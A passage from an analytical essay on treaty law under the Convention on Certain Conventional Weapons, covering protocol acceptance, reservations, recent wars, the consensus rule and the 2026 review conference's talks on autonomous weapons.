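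Governments have also had few recent occasions to explain why they have not accepted particular protocols. The 2025 conference on Protocol V could not agree on its agenda or rules of procedure, though it asked the next meeting of experts to work on bringing in more parties. Anews reports that procedural disputes at the 2026 review conference of the whole Convention prevented any review of how states were carrying out their obligations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) attributes the cancellation of several formal meetings that week to Russian objections over procedure.

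### Whether the minimum constrains anyone

Only about 4 per cent of the parties have accepted just two protocols, the minimum for joining, which suggests that few states wanted to join the Convention but objected to most of its rules. Most states also accepted more than the minimum when there were fewer protocols to choose from. Of the present parties, 53 joined before the laser protocol was adopted, and 49 of them accepted all three protocols then available. The other four, France, Benin, Israel and the United States, have since accepted others.

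The five parties that have accepted only two protocols, the minimum, do not seem to have chosen the least demanding pair. Since 1995, that pair has probably been Protocols I and IV, which ban weapons that few armies have ever wanted or possessed, but no party has accepted only those two. Seven parties, including three of the five, have not accepted Protocol I, which the United States accepted in 1995.

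Based on current acceptances, raising the minimum to three subjects would exclude five states, and raising it to four would exclude 25, among them Israel, South Korea and Türkiye. If the Convention were a package treaty, all 44 states with a gap would have to accept more or leave, including Japan, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. These figures are upper limits on the losses, since some governments would presumably accept another protocol to stay in. Britain, for example, says it was already following the rules it had not accepted.

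The current minimum number of protocols a state must accept may still be keeping some states out, which a count of parties would not show. The effect seems unlikely to be large, because a government that wanted to take part as a party would take on very little by accepting Protocols I and IV. A government that wanted only to follow the discussions would not need to join. Azerbaijan and Thailand, for example, attended the 2025 conference as observers without being parties to the Convention. The delegations that rejected the proposed minimum in 1980 are unnamed, so it is impossible to check whether they later joined. The depositary's record contains no declaration from any of the four states that signed but never ratified, so it does not show their reasons.

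## What binds two states that have accepted different protocols

In a war between two parties to the Convention, a protocol applies between them only if both have accepted it. Türkiye has accepted Protocols I and IV and the amended mines protocol, while Singapore has accepted Protocols I, III and IV. If they fought each other, the bans on undetectable fragments (Protocol I) and blinding lasers (Protocol IV) would apply between them. The amended mines protocol and Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, would not, because only one of the two states has accepted each.

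### How Article 7 works

Article 7(1) of the Convention covers conflicts in which one party has not accepted a protocol. The parties that have accepted it "shall remain bound" by it in their mutual relations. Suppose that A and B have accepted Protocol III, C has not, and A and C are allies against B. Neither A nor B may drop incendiary bombs on a military target inside one of the other's towns. The protocol does not restrict C's attacks on B or B's attacks on C.

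The drafters spelled this out because the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only if every belligerent was a party to it, so a single non-party entering a war could release everyone else from the rules. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 dropped that condition, and Article 7(1) follows them.

Article 7(2) lets a state not bound by a protocol bring it into force for a particular war. The state must accept the protocol, apply it and notify the depositary, and the protocol's parties must then observe it towards that state. The paragraph contains neither the six-month wait that follows an ordinary acceptance nor the two-protocol minimum. A state outside the Convention could therefore apparently take on a single protocol for the length of a war, although it could not join the Convention on those terms. Because the paragraph covers only a state that "accepts and applies" the protocol,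 that state would presumably lose the benefit if it stopped following the rules.

The Netherlands proposed this text in 1980 to replace an earlier draft on "provisional application", according to the United Nations report of the conference's working group. Delegates had objected that the earlier draft gave the Secretary-General a role he could not very well perform, and that no clause of the treaty could have any effect before the treaty was in force. The Dutch therefore limited Article 7 to wars in which the Convention was in force and at least one belligerent was a party. For all other wars, they proposed a separate resolution appealing to the belligerents. The working group left that resolution to the full conference.

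The depositary's record contains no notice under Article 7(2) from any state. This is weak evidence that no state has used the paragraph, since the Secretary-General has to pass such notices on only to the parties concerned. But it would not be surprising if none had, because a government that wanted an enemy to follow a protocol would have to give up the same weapon itself in the middle of a war.

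Article 7(4) extends the idea to movements fighting colonial rule, foreign occupation or a racist regime. An authority representing the people in such a struggle can undertake by declaration to apply the Geneva Conventions, the Convention and the relevant protocols, which then bind both sides immediately. Several states that might have faced such a declaration have ruled it out in advance. Israel, Singapore and Türkiye have declared that Article 7(4) will not apply to them, and the United States excluded the part that could have applied to it. Britain said such a declaration would bind it only if it had expressly recognised the authority.

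### Counting pairs of states

A protocol applies between two states only if both have accepted it, so its coverage can be measured in pairs of states. A group of *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each state can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. The Convention's 128 parties make 8,128 pairs. The table applies the formula to the number of parties that UNODA listed for each protocol in March 2025.

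| Protocol | Parties | Share of the 128 parties | Pairs in which both accept | Share of the 8,128 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, undetectable fragments | 121 | 95% | 7,260 | 89% |
| III, incendiary weapons | 117 | 91% | 6,786 | 83% |
| IV, blinding lasers | 111 | 87% | 6,105 | 75% |
| II, amended | 107 | 84% | 5,671 | 70% |
| V, explosive remnants | 99 | 77% | 4,851 | 60% |
| II, original | 96 | 75% | 4,560 | 56% |

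A protocol applies between two states only if both have accepted it, so the share of pairs it covers is close to the square of the share of parties that have accepted it. If three quarters of the parties accept a protocol, for example, it covers about nine sixteenths of the pairs. Twenty-nine parties have not accepted Protocol V. In 2,871 pairs only one state has accepted it, and in another 406 neither has. If one of the 29 accepted it, the protocol would apply to 99 more pairs.

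The shares are much lower if the count includes states outside the Convention. The 193 members of the United Nations, together with the Holy See and the State of Palestine, make 18,915 pairs. Protocol I applies to 38% of these pairs and Protocol V to 26%.

Almost any two parties have at least one protocol in common. The state-by-state table in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties* (2024) shows about thirty pairs with none, fewer than one in two hundred. For example, Algeria has accepted Protocols I, III and IV, while Burundi has accepted only the original mines protocol and Protocol V. The Convention would apply to a war between them, but none of its rules on weapons would.

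The main weakness of the count is that it gives every pair of states the same weight, although few pairs ever fight and most wars are between neighbours or established rivals. Luxembourg and Uruguay count for as much as India and Pakistan. The count would overstate how many wars the rules reach if governments tended to decline the protocols that would restrict them against a likely enemy. No protocol applies between the two Koreas, and none was in force between Israel and Iran when they fought in June 2025, because Iran has never joined. But India and Pakistan have each accepted all five protocols, as have Russia and Ukraine, so rivalry doesn't reliably keep states out.

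Some pairs of parties are also bound to each other only on paper, because one does not recognise the other as a state. The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces a note that Canada, which did not then recognise Palestine, sent to the Secretary-General on 16 January 2015, ten days after he circulated Palestine's accession. The United States later denied having treaty relations with Palestine under Protocol V. Israel does not recognise Palestine either, so treaty relations are among the most doubtful between the two parties most likely to need the rules. Even on paper, Protocol I is the only protocol that both have accepted.

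Some duties also apply regardless of whether two states have accepted the same protocol. The ban on transferring blinding lasers applies whoever receives them. A civil war may involve only one state, so the rules that apply depend on which protocols that state has accepted. Under Article 1(3) of *Amended Protocol II*, if a civil war breaks out on a party's territory, each side must apply the protocol, including the rebels, who never had a chance to accept or refuse it.

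### Two mines protocols at once

Because the 1980 mines protocol is still in force alongside the amended one, the rules that apply between two states depend on which versions each has accepted. Of the Convention's parties, 84 have accepted both versions, 23 only the amended one, 12 only the original and nine neither.

| Position of the two states | Version in force between them | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
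| Both have accepted the amended version | Amended | 5,671 |
| Both have accepted the original, but at least one has not accepted the amended version | Original | 1,074 |
| One has accepted only the original, the other only the amended version | Neither, on the plain text | 276 |
| At least one has accepted neither version | Neither | 1,107 |

Where both states have accepted both versions of the mines protocol, the amended one governs because it is their later agreement on the same subject. If France, which has accepted both, fought Mexico, which has accepted only the original, only the 1980 rules would apply between them. A US Senate report on the amended protocol lists the improvements the United States had wanted, including rules for civil wars, a requirement that common equipment can detect mines, and a duty on whoever lays mines to take responsibility for them. Mexico would not have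 to follow these rules against France. France could also follow only the 1980 rules, though an army that has bought its mines and trained its engineers for the stricter rules has little reason to do so.

Some of the 276 pairs with no version in common are neighbours. Uzbekistan, for example, has accepted only the 1980 version and Afghanistan only the amended one. Both governments have promised to limit their use of mines, but those promises apparently do not bind them in relation to each other.

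The counter-argument rests on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties. By default, a state that joins a treaty after an amendment takes effect is also a party to the old text in its relations with states that never accepted the amendment. Afghanistan joined in 2017, long after the amended version took effect, so under this rule the 1980 version would apply between it and Uzbekistan. But the rule does not apply if the treaty or the joining state indicates otherwise. The Weapons Convention requires separate consent to each protocol, the depositary keeps a separate list of parties for each version, and Afghanistan consented only to the amended one. The argument that nothing is in force between the two states therefore seems stronger, although an Afghan or Uzbek government that wanted the rules to apply could plausibly rely on the Vienna Convention.

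States have also modified the amended version for themselves. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, the depositary's record for that version, shows that Belarus, China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine used the option to postpone some technical standards. Those postponements ran out by December 2007. Other qualifications have no end date:

- South Korea declared that "cessation of active hostilities", the moment from which a party must clear or secure its minefields, means the point at which a stable peace replaces the armistice on the peninsula. The fighting there stopped in 1953.
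- Israel and the United States reserved the right to use certain hand-placed explosive devices to destroy food or drink that an enemy force is likely to use, if they take precautions for civilians.
- Russia stated that in some circumstances, such as repeated crossings by armed intruders, the line of the state border can serve as part of the marking around a minefield.

The record lists no objections to any of these. South Korea's declaration probably matters most, since it postpones one of the protocol's main duties until the two Koreas reach a peace settlement.

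### The American reservation on incendiary weapons

The American reservation to Protocol III, by contrast, drew objections from sixteen governments. It qualifies the protocol's two rules on attacking military targets among civilians, which ban air-delivered incendiary attacks (Article 2(2)) and limit other incendiary attacks (Article 2(3)). The United States claims a right to depart from these rules where "it is judged" that incendiary weapons would do less harm than the alternatives, and in those cases it keeps only the duty to take precautions.

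All sixteen objections are dated 1 to 5 February 2010 in the depositary's record. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that does not object within twelve months of being notified of a reservation counts as having accepted it, so the governments were probably trying to meet that deadline. The objecting states were Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

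They mainly argued that the reservation removed the rule. The Netherlands and Portugal pointed out that Article 2(2) allows no exceptions. Finland and Sweden noted that the reservation ignored the requirement of clear separation in Article 2(3), and Belgium thought it could deprive the protocol of any useful effect. Germany objected that it let a commander decide whether the protocol's rules should apply. In perhaps the most precise criticism, Switzerland said that the two paragraphs were meant to replace and strengthen the general duties that already protect civilians, and that the reservation did not take account of this. A commander who weighs expected harm against the harm from other weapons is doing roughly what the general law of war already requires.

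The United States publicly defended the reservation on two grounds. It had a long-standing concern about how to destroy biological weapons facilities safely. It also argued that the reservation is consistent with the protocol's purpose of protecting civilians, because the reservation applies only where incendiaries would harm fewer civilians than other weapons would, and an absolute ban would sometimes lead to more civilian deaths.

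The disagreement is partly about what the protocol is for. Britain objected to the reservation if the protocol's purpose was to restrict incendiary weapons as such, but not if it was to protect civilians from the weapons' side effects, provided that the reservation was narrowly aimed at biological weapons facilities and similar targets and did not weaken the duty to take precautions.

The governments also disagreed about whether American explanations could narrow the reservation, whose text does not mention biological weapons or any other specific kind of target. Denmark welcomed the narrower account but still objected to the reservation's "broad and general formulation". Finland also studied the explanations and was not fully satisfied. The objectors seem to have the stronger argument here. A later American commander could rely on the written reservation to attack a barracks in a town centre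 with incendiary weapons, and the public assurances would not clearly prevent it. The American case is stronger on biological weapons targets, which the objectors hardly discuss in their statements.

Fifteen of the sixteen objecting states said that their objections would not stop the treaty from applying between them and the United States. Denmark did not say whether its objection would. Refusing to apply the treaty would have gained the objecting states nothing, since the United States would then have owed them no duties under Protocol III. Keeping the protocol in force preserved the parts that the reservation does not affect, including the ban on attacking civilians themselves with incendiary weapons.

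The effect of the two disputed paragraphs between the United States and an objector is less clear. Under the ordinary rule in the Vienna Convention, the provisions concerned do not apply between the two states to the extent of the reservation. The objector would then be in almost the same position as a state that had accepted the reservation. Norway and Sweden tried to avoid this result by declaring the protocol in force in its entirety, "without the United States of America benefiting from its reservation", and Finland said that the reservation had no legal effect between it and the United States. They reason that a reservation contrary to a treaty's purpose is not permitted and so has no effect. The obvious reply is that treaty obligations depend on consent, and the United States never agreed to the protocol without the reservation. No court has settled the question for this protocol.

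The practical effect on the objectors is likely to be small, because twelve of the sixteen are now American allies in NATO. Their disagreement with Washington is more likely to arise in planning joint operations than in fighting each other. China and Russia did not object, so the reservation applies between them and the United States. Because reservations are reciprocal, either could claim the same exception against American forces. Of the 6,786 pairs of parties to Protocol III, 116 include the United States, and in none of these can both states be sure that the full text applies.

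### Rules that bind every state

Customary law, which arises from consistent state practice accepted as law, still binds two states with no protocol in common. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand/Cambodia* (2025) lists several of its rules on attacks. Forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, take all feasible precautions, and give effective warnings unless circumstances do not permit it. They may not launch attacks that cannot discriminate between civilians and combatants, or that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

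Some of the protocols' provisions restate existing law. The United Nations working group recorded in 1980 that the treaty consisted "primarily of new prohibitions or restrictions" but also restated some existing obligations. When it signed in 1982, the United States said that, apart from certain provisions restating existing law, the treaty contained "new contractual rules" that would bind only the states that accepted them. Neither listed the restated provisions. The ban on attacking civilians with incendiary weapons is fairly clearly a restatement, because nobody may attack civilians with any weapon. The ban on air-delivered incendiary attacks against military targets in towns is new, as the dispute over the American reservation confirms.

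A treaty rule can also become customary law after the treaty is written. Many lawyers now regard the bans on undetectable fragments (Protocol I) and blinding lasers (Protocol IV) as binding on all states, since armies have almost never used either weapon. If they are right, counting the pairs of states that have both accepted these protocols understates their reach, and a state gains very little by declining either one. The argument is harder to make for Protocol III's strictest paragraph or for the technical standards on mines, which several major military powers have qualified or postponed.

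The preamble also contains a version of the Martens clause, a traditional formula in the law of war. Under it, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty rule applies. But these principles are too general for an artillery officer to work out from them which shells to use. If a state loses a protocol's protection because its enemy never accepted the protocol, it can usually still cite a general rule, but it has to argue about the facts of each attack, including what the attacker knew and expected.

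### Gaps and breaches in recent wars

An army that uses a weapon in a way that a protocol prohibits breaches that protocol if it was in force between the two sides. If it was not in force, the army has not broken the protocol, but the attack can still violate customary law or another treaty.

**Russia and Ukraine** have accepted the same protocols. The Soviet Union, whose place Russia took, and Ukraine both ratified the Convention with all three original protocols in June 1982. Ukraine accepted the amended mines protocol in 1999 and Russia did so in 2005, and both have also accepted the protocols on lasers and explosive remnants. All these protocols were in force for both states before Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and the period for which both had postponed some mines standards had long since ended. An air-delivered incendiary attack by either state on a military target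 in a Ukrainian or Russian town would therefore break Protocol III. The remaining legal disputes would be about facts and definitions, such as whether a particular munition was "primarily designed" to burn.

Even if two warring states have accepted all five protocols, the Convention gives no one the job of finding out who is right when they accuse each other of violations. In 1980 Belgium, France, West Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands proposed a committee of experts on compliance, which Italy described as competent to verify alleged violations. The working group could not agree on it, partly because several delegations said they had received the proposal too recently to take a position. France and Italy expressed regret about this when they signed the Convention.

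Cambodia and Thailand had no protocol in force between them when they fought for five days in July 2025 and again from 8 December. Cambodia joined the Convention in March 1997 and has accepted everything except Protocol V. Thailand was not a party when UNODA updated its list in March 2025 and has not joined since. Under Article 7(2), Thailand could have brought Cambodia's protocols into force for the fighting, but the depositary's record contains no notice from Thailand.

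The governments nevertheless argued about mines, because both have joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Cambodia's mine action authority said the mines on the border were left over from past wars and called for a technical investigation with neutral participants. According to the Thai newspaper Khaosod, a Thai army spokesman rejected this in December 2025. He said that Cambodia had recently laid most of the mines found there, including those in seven incidents that injured Thai personnel, and that earlier Thai surveys of the border had never found the PMN-2, the type of mine in question. In February 2026 the Thai navy reported six more PMN-2 mines in new condition and said it would pursue the matter through international mechanisms (The Nation, *Navy says six new PMN-2 landmines found in Trat border area*, 2026). If Thailand is right, Cambodia broke the Mine Ban Treaty. It did not break the amended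 mines protocol in relation to Thailand, because Cambodia has accepted that protocol but Thailand has not.

None of the Convention's protocols prohibits cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, and neither state has joined the separate treaty that bans them. Human Rights Watch says that Thailand's last confirmed use was in July 2025 and considers any use in populated areas unlawfully indiscriminate. In Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), the head of Cambodia's mine-clearance agency estimated that 6 to 7 million Thai bomblets had affected 349 villages and nearly 300,000 hectares. These are one belligerent's figures, reported by its state news agency, and they may be too high.

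Protocol V was written for this kind of aftermath. If both states had accepted it, Cambodia would have to clear the remnants on its own territory, and Thailand would have to help where feasible. Neither state has accepted it. Even if Thailand had joined the Convention before the war and accepted all the protocols, Cambodia would have had no claim to Thai help under Protocol V, because Cambodia itself has not accepted it.

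Israel and Lebanon share only some protocols. During their war of 2006 they shared none, because Lebanon was not a party to the Convention. It joined on 5 April 2017 with Protocols I and III and the amended mines protocol, which took effect for it six months later. Israel has accepted Protocol I, the original and amended mines protocols, and Protocol IV. When fighting resumed in October 2023, the two had Protocol I and the amended mines protocol in common, but no shared protocol on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers or explosive remnants. Israel's main opponent was Hezbollah, an armed group that cannot join the Convention. But when Israel joined the Convention, it declared that it would also apply the protocols it had accepted to conflicts that are not between states.

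The dispute over incendiary effects is about white phosphorus, which ignites in air and which armies use mainly for smoke and illumination. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2024) verified its use by Israeli forces in at least 17 municipalities since October 2023, including five where shells burst in the air over populated residential areas. The organisation had no evidence of burn injuries but heard accounts that suggested respiratory damage. Lebanon's health ministry counted at least 173 people injured by exposure. Human Rights Watch's *White Phosphorus* (2026) documents another 23 incidents in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026.

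Israel has not accepted Protocol III, but doing so would probably have made no difference. The protocol does not cover smoke shells and flares, and Human Rights Watch accepts that white phosphorus munitions fall outside its definition for the same reason. The organization's list of earlier reported uses includes those by the American-led coalition in Iraq and Syria in 2017 and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen in 2016, although both the United States and Saudi Arabia had accepted Protocol III by then. The gap is in the protocol's wording, so it would remain even if every state accepted the protocol.

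Human Rights Watch argues instead that bursting these shells over populated areas is indiscriminate and so violates the general law of war, which binds Israel whichever protocols it has accepted. If that is correct, the attacks breached customary law even though the treaty did not cover them. The organisation also invokes the Martens clause, arguing that the injuries are incompatible with the principles of humanity. It still wants a new rule on white phosphorus, which suggests that it does not expect the general rules to be enough. In November 2026 several parties asked the review conference for dedicated discussions on incendiary weapons over the following year, but a small number opposed the proposal and the conference rejected it, according to Yeni Şafak's *HRW official says Israel's white phosphorus use violated international law* (2026).

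## Why new protocols need consensus although accepting them is optional

A few parties could stop the discussion of incendiary weapons in November 2026 because the Convention's meetings decide by consensus. The parties also adopt new protocols by consensus, so in practice any party can block one. This is odd in a treaty that lets parties choose which protocols to accept. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can decline to be bound by it under Article 4, so it seems to have no need to keep other governments from adopting it.

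### What Article 8 requires

Under Article 8, any party may propose an additional protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The Secretary-General notifies the other parties and asks whether they want a conference, and must convene one promptly if a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. According to the United Nations report on the 1980 working group, its chairman put forward one version that would have capped the required number at forty, but the final text sets only the minimum of eighteen.

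The Secretary-General must invite every state to such a conference, including those outside the Convention, and all of them may participate fully in negotiating the protocol. For an existing protocol, only the parties that have accepted it may propose or adopt amendments, though states outside the Convention may attend as observers. Thailand could therefore help write a protocol on autonomous weapons without joining the Convention, but it could only observe while others amended the mines protocol. The drafters probably made this distinction because an amendment changes obligations that particular states have already accepted, whereas a new protocol has no parties yet.

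Read literally, Article 8 gives Israel and Türkiye no say over an amendment to Protocol III, because neither has accepted that protocol. This would do little to help governments that want stricter rules on incendiary weapons, since the United States, Russia and China have all accepted the protocol and could still object.

The parties can also consider new protocols at review conferences. At first, Article 8 allowed any party to request one if ten years had passed without a conference on amendments or new protocols, and the parties have since scheduled them by agreement. In 2001, for example, they decided to hold the next one by 2006, according to a United Nations paper on their use of the article. Protocol IV came out of the 1995 review conference and Protocol V out of a 2003 meeting of the parties, so neither depended on the Secretary-General finding a majority.

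### Where the consensus rule comes from

Article 8 provides that additional protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", but it does not mention consensus. The 1980 drafts use almost the same phrase without explaining it. Defenders of consensus can argue that the phrase carries over the working method of the 1980 conference. The working group's report gives this argument some support, because it records that delegations reached no agreement on disputed points and never records a vote. But the phrase could equally mean that states must adopt a protocol at a diplomatic conference open to all, whatever voting rule that conference chooses. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also weakens the case for a veto. Its default rule for international conferences is adoption by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

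The review conferences' rules do not settle the question. Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) requires the conference to take decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention", which leads back to the unexplained phrase. The draft has 52 rules but no chapter on voting. Several rules have the president put motions to the conference "for decision" without stating the majority needed. Only one rule expressly gives effect to a single objection, and it concerns a minor point. An objection prevents the conference from waiving the 24 hours' notice needed to suspend a rule.

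Consensus in the Convention is therefore a practice. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman describe it as the norm in UN disarmament talks, even in bodies whose mandates do not require it. Groups of governmental experts, for instance, have no formal rules of procedure, but one expert's objection has sometimes blocked a report. Asking for a vote counts as a formal objection, so a delegation cannot call for one to test its support without breaking consensus.

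Conferences would also find it hard to change the practice themselves. The 2006 draft lets a conference amend its rules by "a decision of the Conference". If conferences take all their decisions by consensus, a state that benefits from the practice can block any change to it.

A majority of the parties may be able to avoid the consensus requirement. If 65 of them asked for a conference on autonomous weapons, the Secretary-General would have to call it, and the conference would adopt its own rules. Supporters of a treaty could then claim that a two-thirds vote was enough. Opponents would reply that the words "in the same manner" ruled this out, and the Convention gives nobody the authority to decide between them. The parties have never tested this. States that opposed a protocol adopted this way would probably not join it, and some might also stop cooperating under the Convention.

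### Why a state blocks a rule it need not accept

A state that stays out of a protocol gains little when its rivals accept it, even though only they are bound. Under Article 7, parties to a protocol owe its duties only to each other and to states that accept and apply it, so an enemy's promise not to use a weapon does not protect an army that keeps that weapon. A state that stays out can lose in several ways when others accept the protocol.

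A protocol makes a weapon harder to defend in public, even for governments that never accepted the protocol, because critics can cite its text as a standard. Sixteen governments did this when they objected to the American reservation on incendiary weapons. Campaigners suggested that Russia obstructed the opening of the 2026 review conference to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Their explanation of Russia's motive is a guess, but it is plausible.

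Adoption also starts a long period of pressure to join. France, the United States and Britain eventually accepted protocols they had long stayed out of. Israel and Türkiye still have not accepted Protocols III and V, so pressure does not always work. But a government that expects its successors to give in may prefer that a protocol not be adopted at all.

Customary law can also bind a state to a protocol's rules even if the state never accepted the protocol. Lawyers generally recognise an exception for a state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming. A government that allowed the text through would find it harder to claim this exception, so refusing consensus is one of the clearest objections it can make. The risk is greater if a protocol is presented as codifying existing law. A state that declines such a protocol is still bound by the law it restates, and critics could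 cite the protocol as an authoritative account of that law.

Arms exporters can lose business because of a protocol they never accept, since governments that accept a ban will stop buying the weapon. Joint military operations would also have to follow two sets of rules if allies of the United States accepted limits on autonomous weapons that it refused. Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, lists France, Germany, Norway and Spain among the states ready to move towards negotiations on these weapons.

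A text that binds no state can still affect later talks. According to Ebo and Prizeman, diplomats treat wording adopted by consensus as "agreed language" and reuse it without negotiating it again. States increasingly dispute old agreed language, especially on nuclear weapons, but reopening it takes effort.

Governments seldom admit to any of these motives, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect. In public, they disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new binding rules or existing law is adequate, as Anews reports. A government may sincerely believe that a rule is unnecessary or harmful whoever adopts it, and would then have a reason to block it even if none of these disadvantages applied.

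### The case for consensus

The argument for consensus is that a protocol without the main military powers changes little. Some delegations made a similar point in 1980, when they wanted the treaty to wait for the great powers. A protocol on autonomous weapons that the leading developers ignored would bind mostly states with few such weapons. Requiring consensus gives the developers a reason to attend and other states a reason to write something the developers might accept. Ebo and Prizeman report that many states consider consensus essential to credible outcomes that can be put into practice, because disarmament directly affects national security.

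The Convention's record supports only part of this argument. The United States helped negotiate Protocol III but did not accept it until 2009. Other delegations may therefore weaken a protocol to satisfy a state that then declines it. The Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body, also works by consensus. In 2024 Mexico complained to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the veto there always serves "the interests of a few States", and argued that consensus should no longer be treated as an imperative.

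In other talks, states have let a text pass while declaring that parts of it do not commit them, which Ebo and Prizeman call dissociation. In July 2025, for example, the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN report on information security but did not block it. The two officials warn that dissociation could encourage an "à la carte" approach. The Convention already gives states a stronger option, the right to decline an entire protocol, which might be expected to make blocking rare.

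States can instead negotiate somewhere that allows voting. The General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on 49 of the 63 draft texts it adopted at its 2025 session, and states increasingly use its procedures to start talks that a consensus rule would block. Governments that wanted complete bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated them in treaties outside the Convention.

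### The road to the 2026 review conference

The parties have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and disputes over procedure have repeatedly interrupted their meetings. In 2023 they could not confirm the rules of procedure for their annual meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that supports a treaty. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), written for the same group, reports that in 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules only with restrictions on observers, so the parties met informally. The 2025 meeting was planned for three days but lasted 31 minutes, and the parties made only administrative and procedural decisions.

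On 4 September 2026, at the end of its three-year mandate, the expert group still agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether the instrument should be binding. Løvold (2026), who works for the advocacy group Lex International, calls the group's report "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. But the report gave the review conference a text to negotiate from.

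Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the review conference launch negotiations. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes their aim as a rule book that would prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control.

### How the mandate lost its verb

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and stalled the same morning. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, so the parties could not adopt an agenda. The president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, moved the discussion into closed informal consultations. The United States proposed five more years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

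Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the text changed over the following days. He is partisan towards the treaty side, but the final wording he gives matches news reports.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
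| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
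| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to the NPR report *Killer robots* (KPBS, 2026). The deal gives the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, according to Politico reporting summarised in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

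Russia's conduct on the last night is hard to explain by a fear of unwanted obligations. The text it refused already required the experts to work by consensus, so Russia could have blocked whatever they wrote, and it could have declined to accept any protocol that resulted. It reportedly objected anyway to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". This suggests that it wanted to avoid the expectation of a treaty, which would have made it politically harder to block one in 2028. A simpler explanation may be that the delegation lacked authority to agree. Its head reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing agreement to negotiations of any kind. Some delegates thought this was a tactic, and nobody outside the Russian government can easily check whether it was true.

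The United States worked towards a similar result by proposing a long process with a non-binding outcome. Løvold describes the United States and Russia as chipping away at the text together. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Russia's refusal may therefore have spared several governments from having to object openly.

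The states that wanted a treaty made most of the concessions. Stanciuc reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. They might have done better to let the talks fail and take the question to the General Assembly, as campaigners had suggested beforehand. But failure could have left the Convention without an expert group on the subject and the developers without a forum for discussing limits. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. That path requires every party to go along with it.

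### How many states wanted binding rules

Reports of the support for binding rules give very different numbers because they count different things:

- The figure of 163 is the number of votes for a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026, which called for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. All UN members could vote, including the 67 outside the Convention.
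- The figure of more than 95 comes from Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, and counts countries that expressed support for a treaty during the review conference. If all of them were parties, they made up about three quarters of the 128.
- The figure of more than 100 dates from 2023, when Reaching Critical Will reported how many states had by then called for a legally binding instrument.
- The figure of 42 counts states that joined a statement by Brazil in September 2025 saying they were ready to move towards negotiations on the experts' draft. Varella's report lists 44 endorsers of the later written version, including Nigeria and Thailand, which are not parties to the Convention.

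The 163 votes for the October resolution are the weakest evidence of support for a binding protocol. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, the other four governments that the EU diplomats named as resisting binding rules in Geneva, had not voted against it. The resolution called for an instrument, and a government can vote for one while hoping it will be voluntary. The 42-state statement is weak evidence for the same reason. France and Germany joined it but then, according to the diplomats, preferred something short of a wholly binding protocol.

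The figure of more than 95 most closely matches the question the conference had to decide, but it is a campaign's own count, and most of the week's discussions were closed. Løvold independently reports that "a clear majority" supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 and that about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. If most of the more than 95 supporters were parties, they exceeded the 65 needed under Article 8 to make the Secretary-General convene a conference.

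### The contrast with blinding lasers

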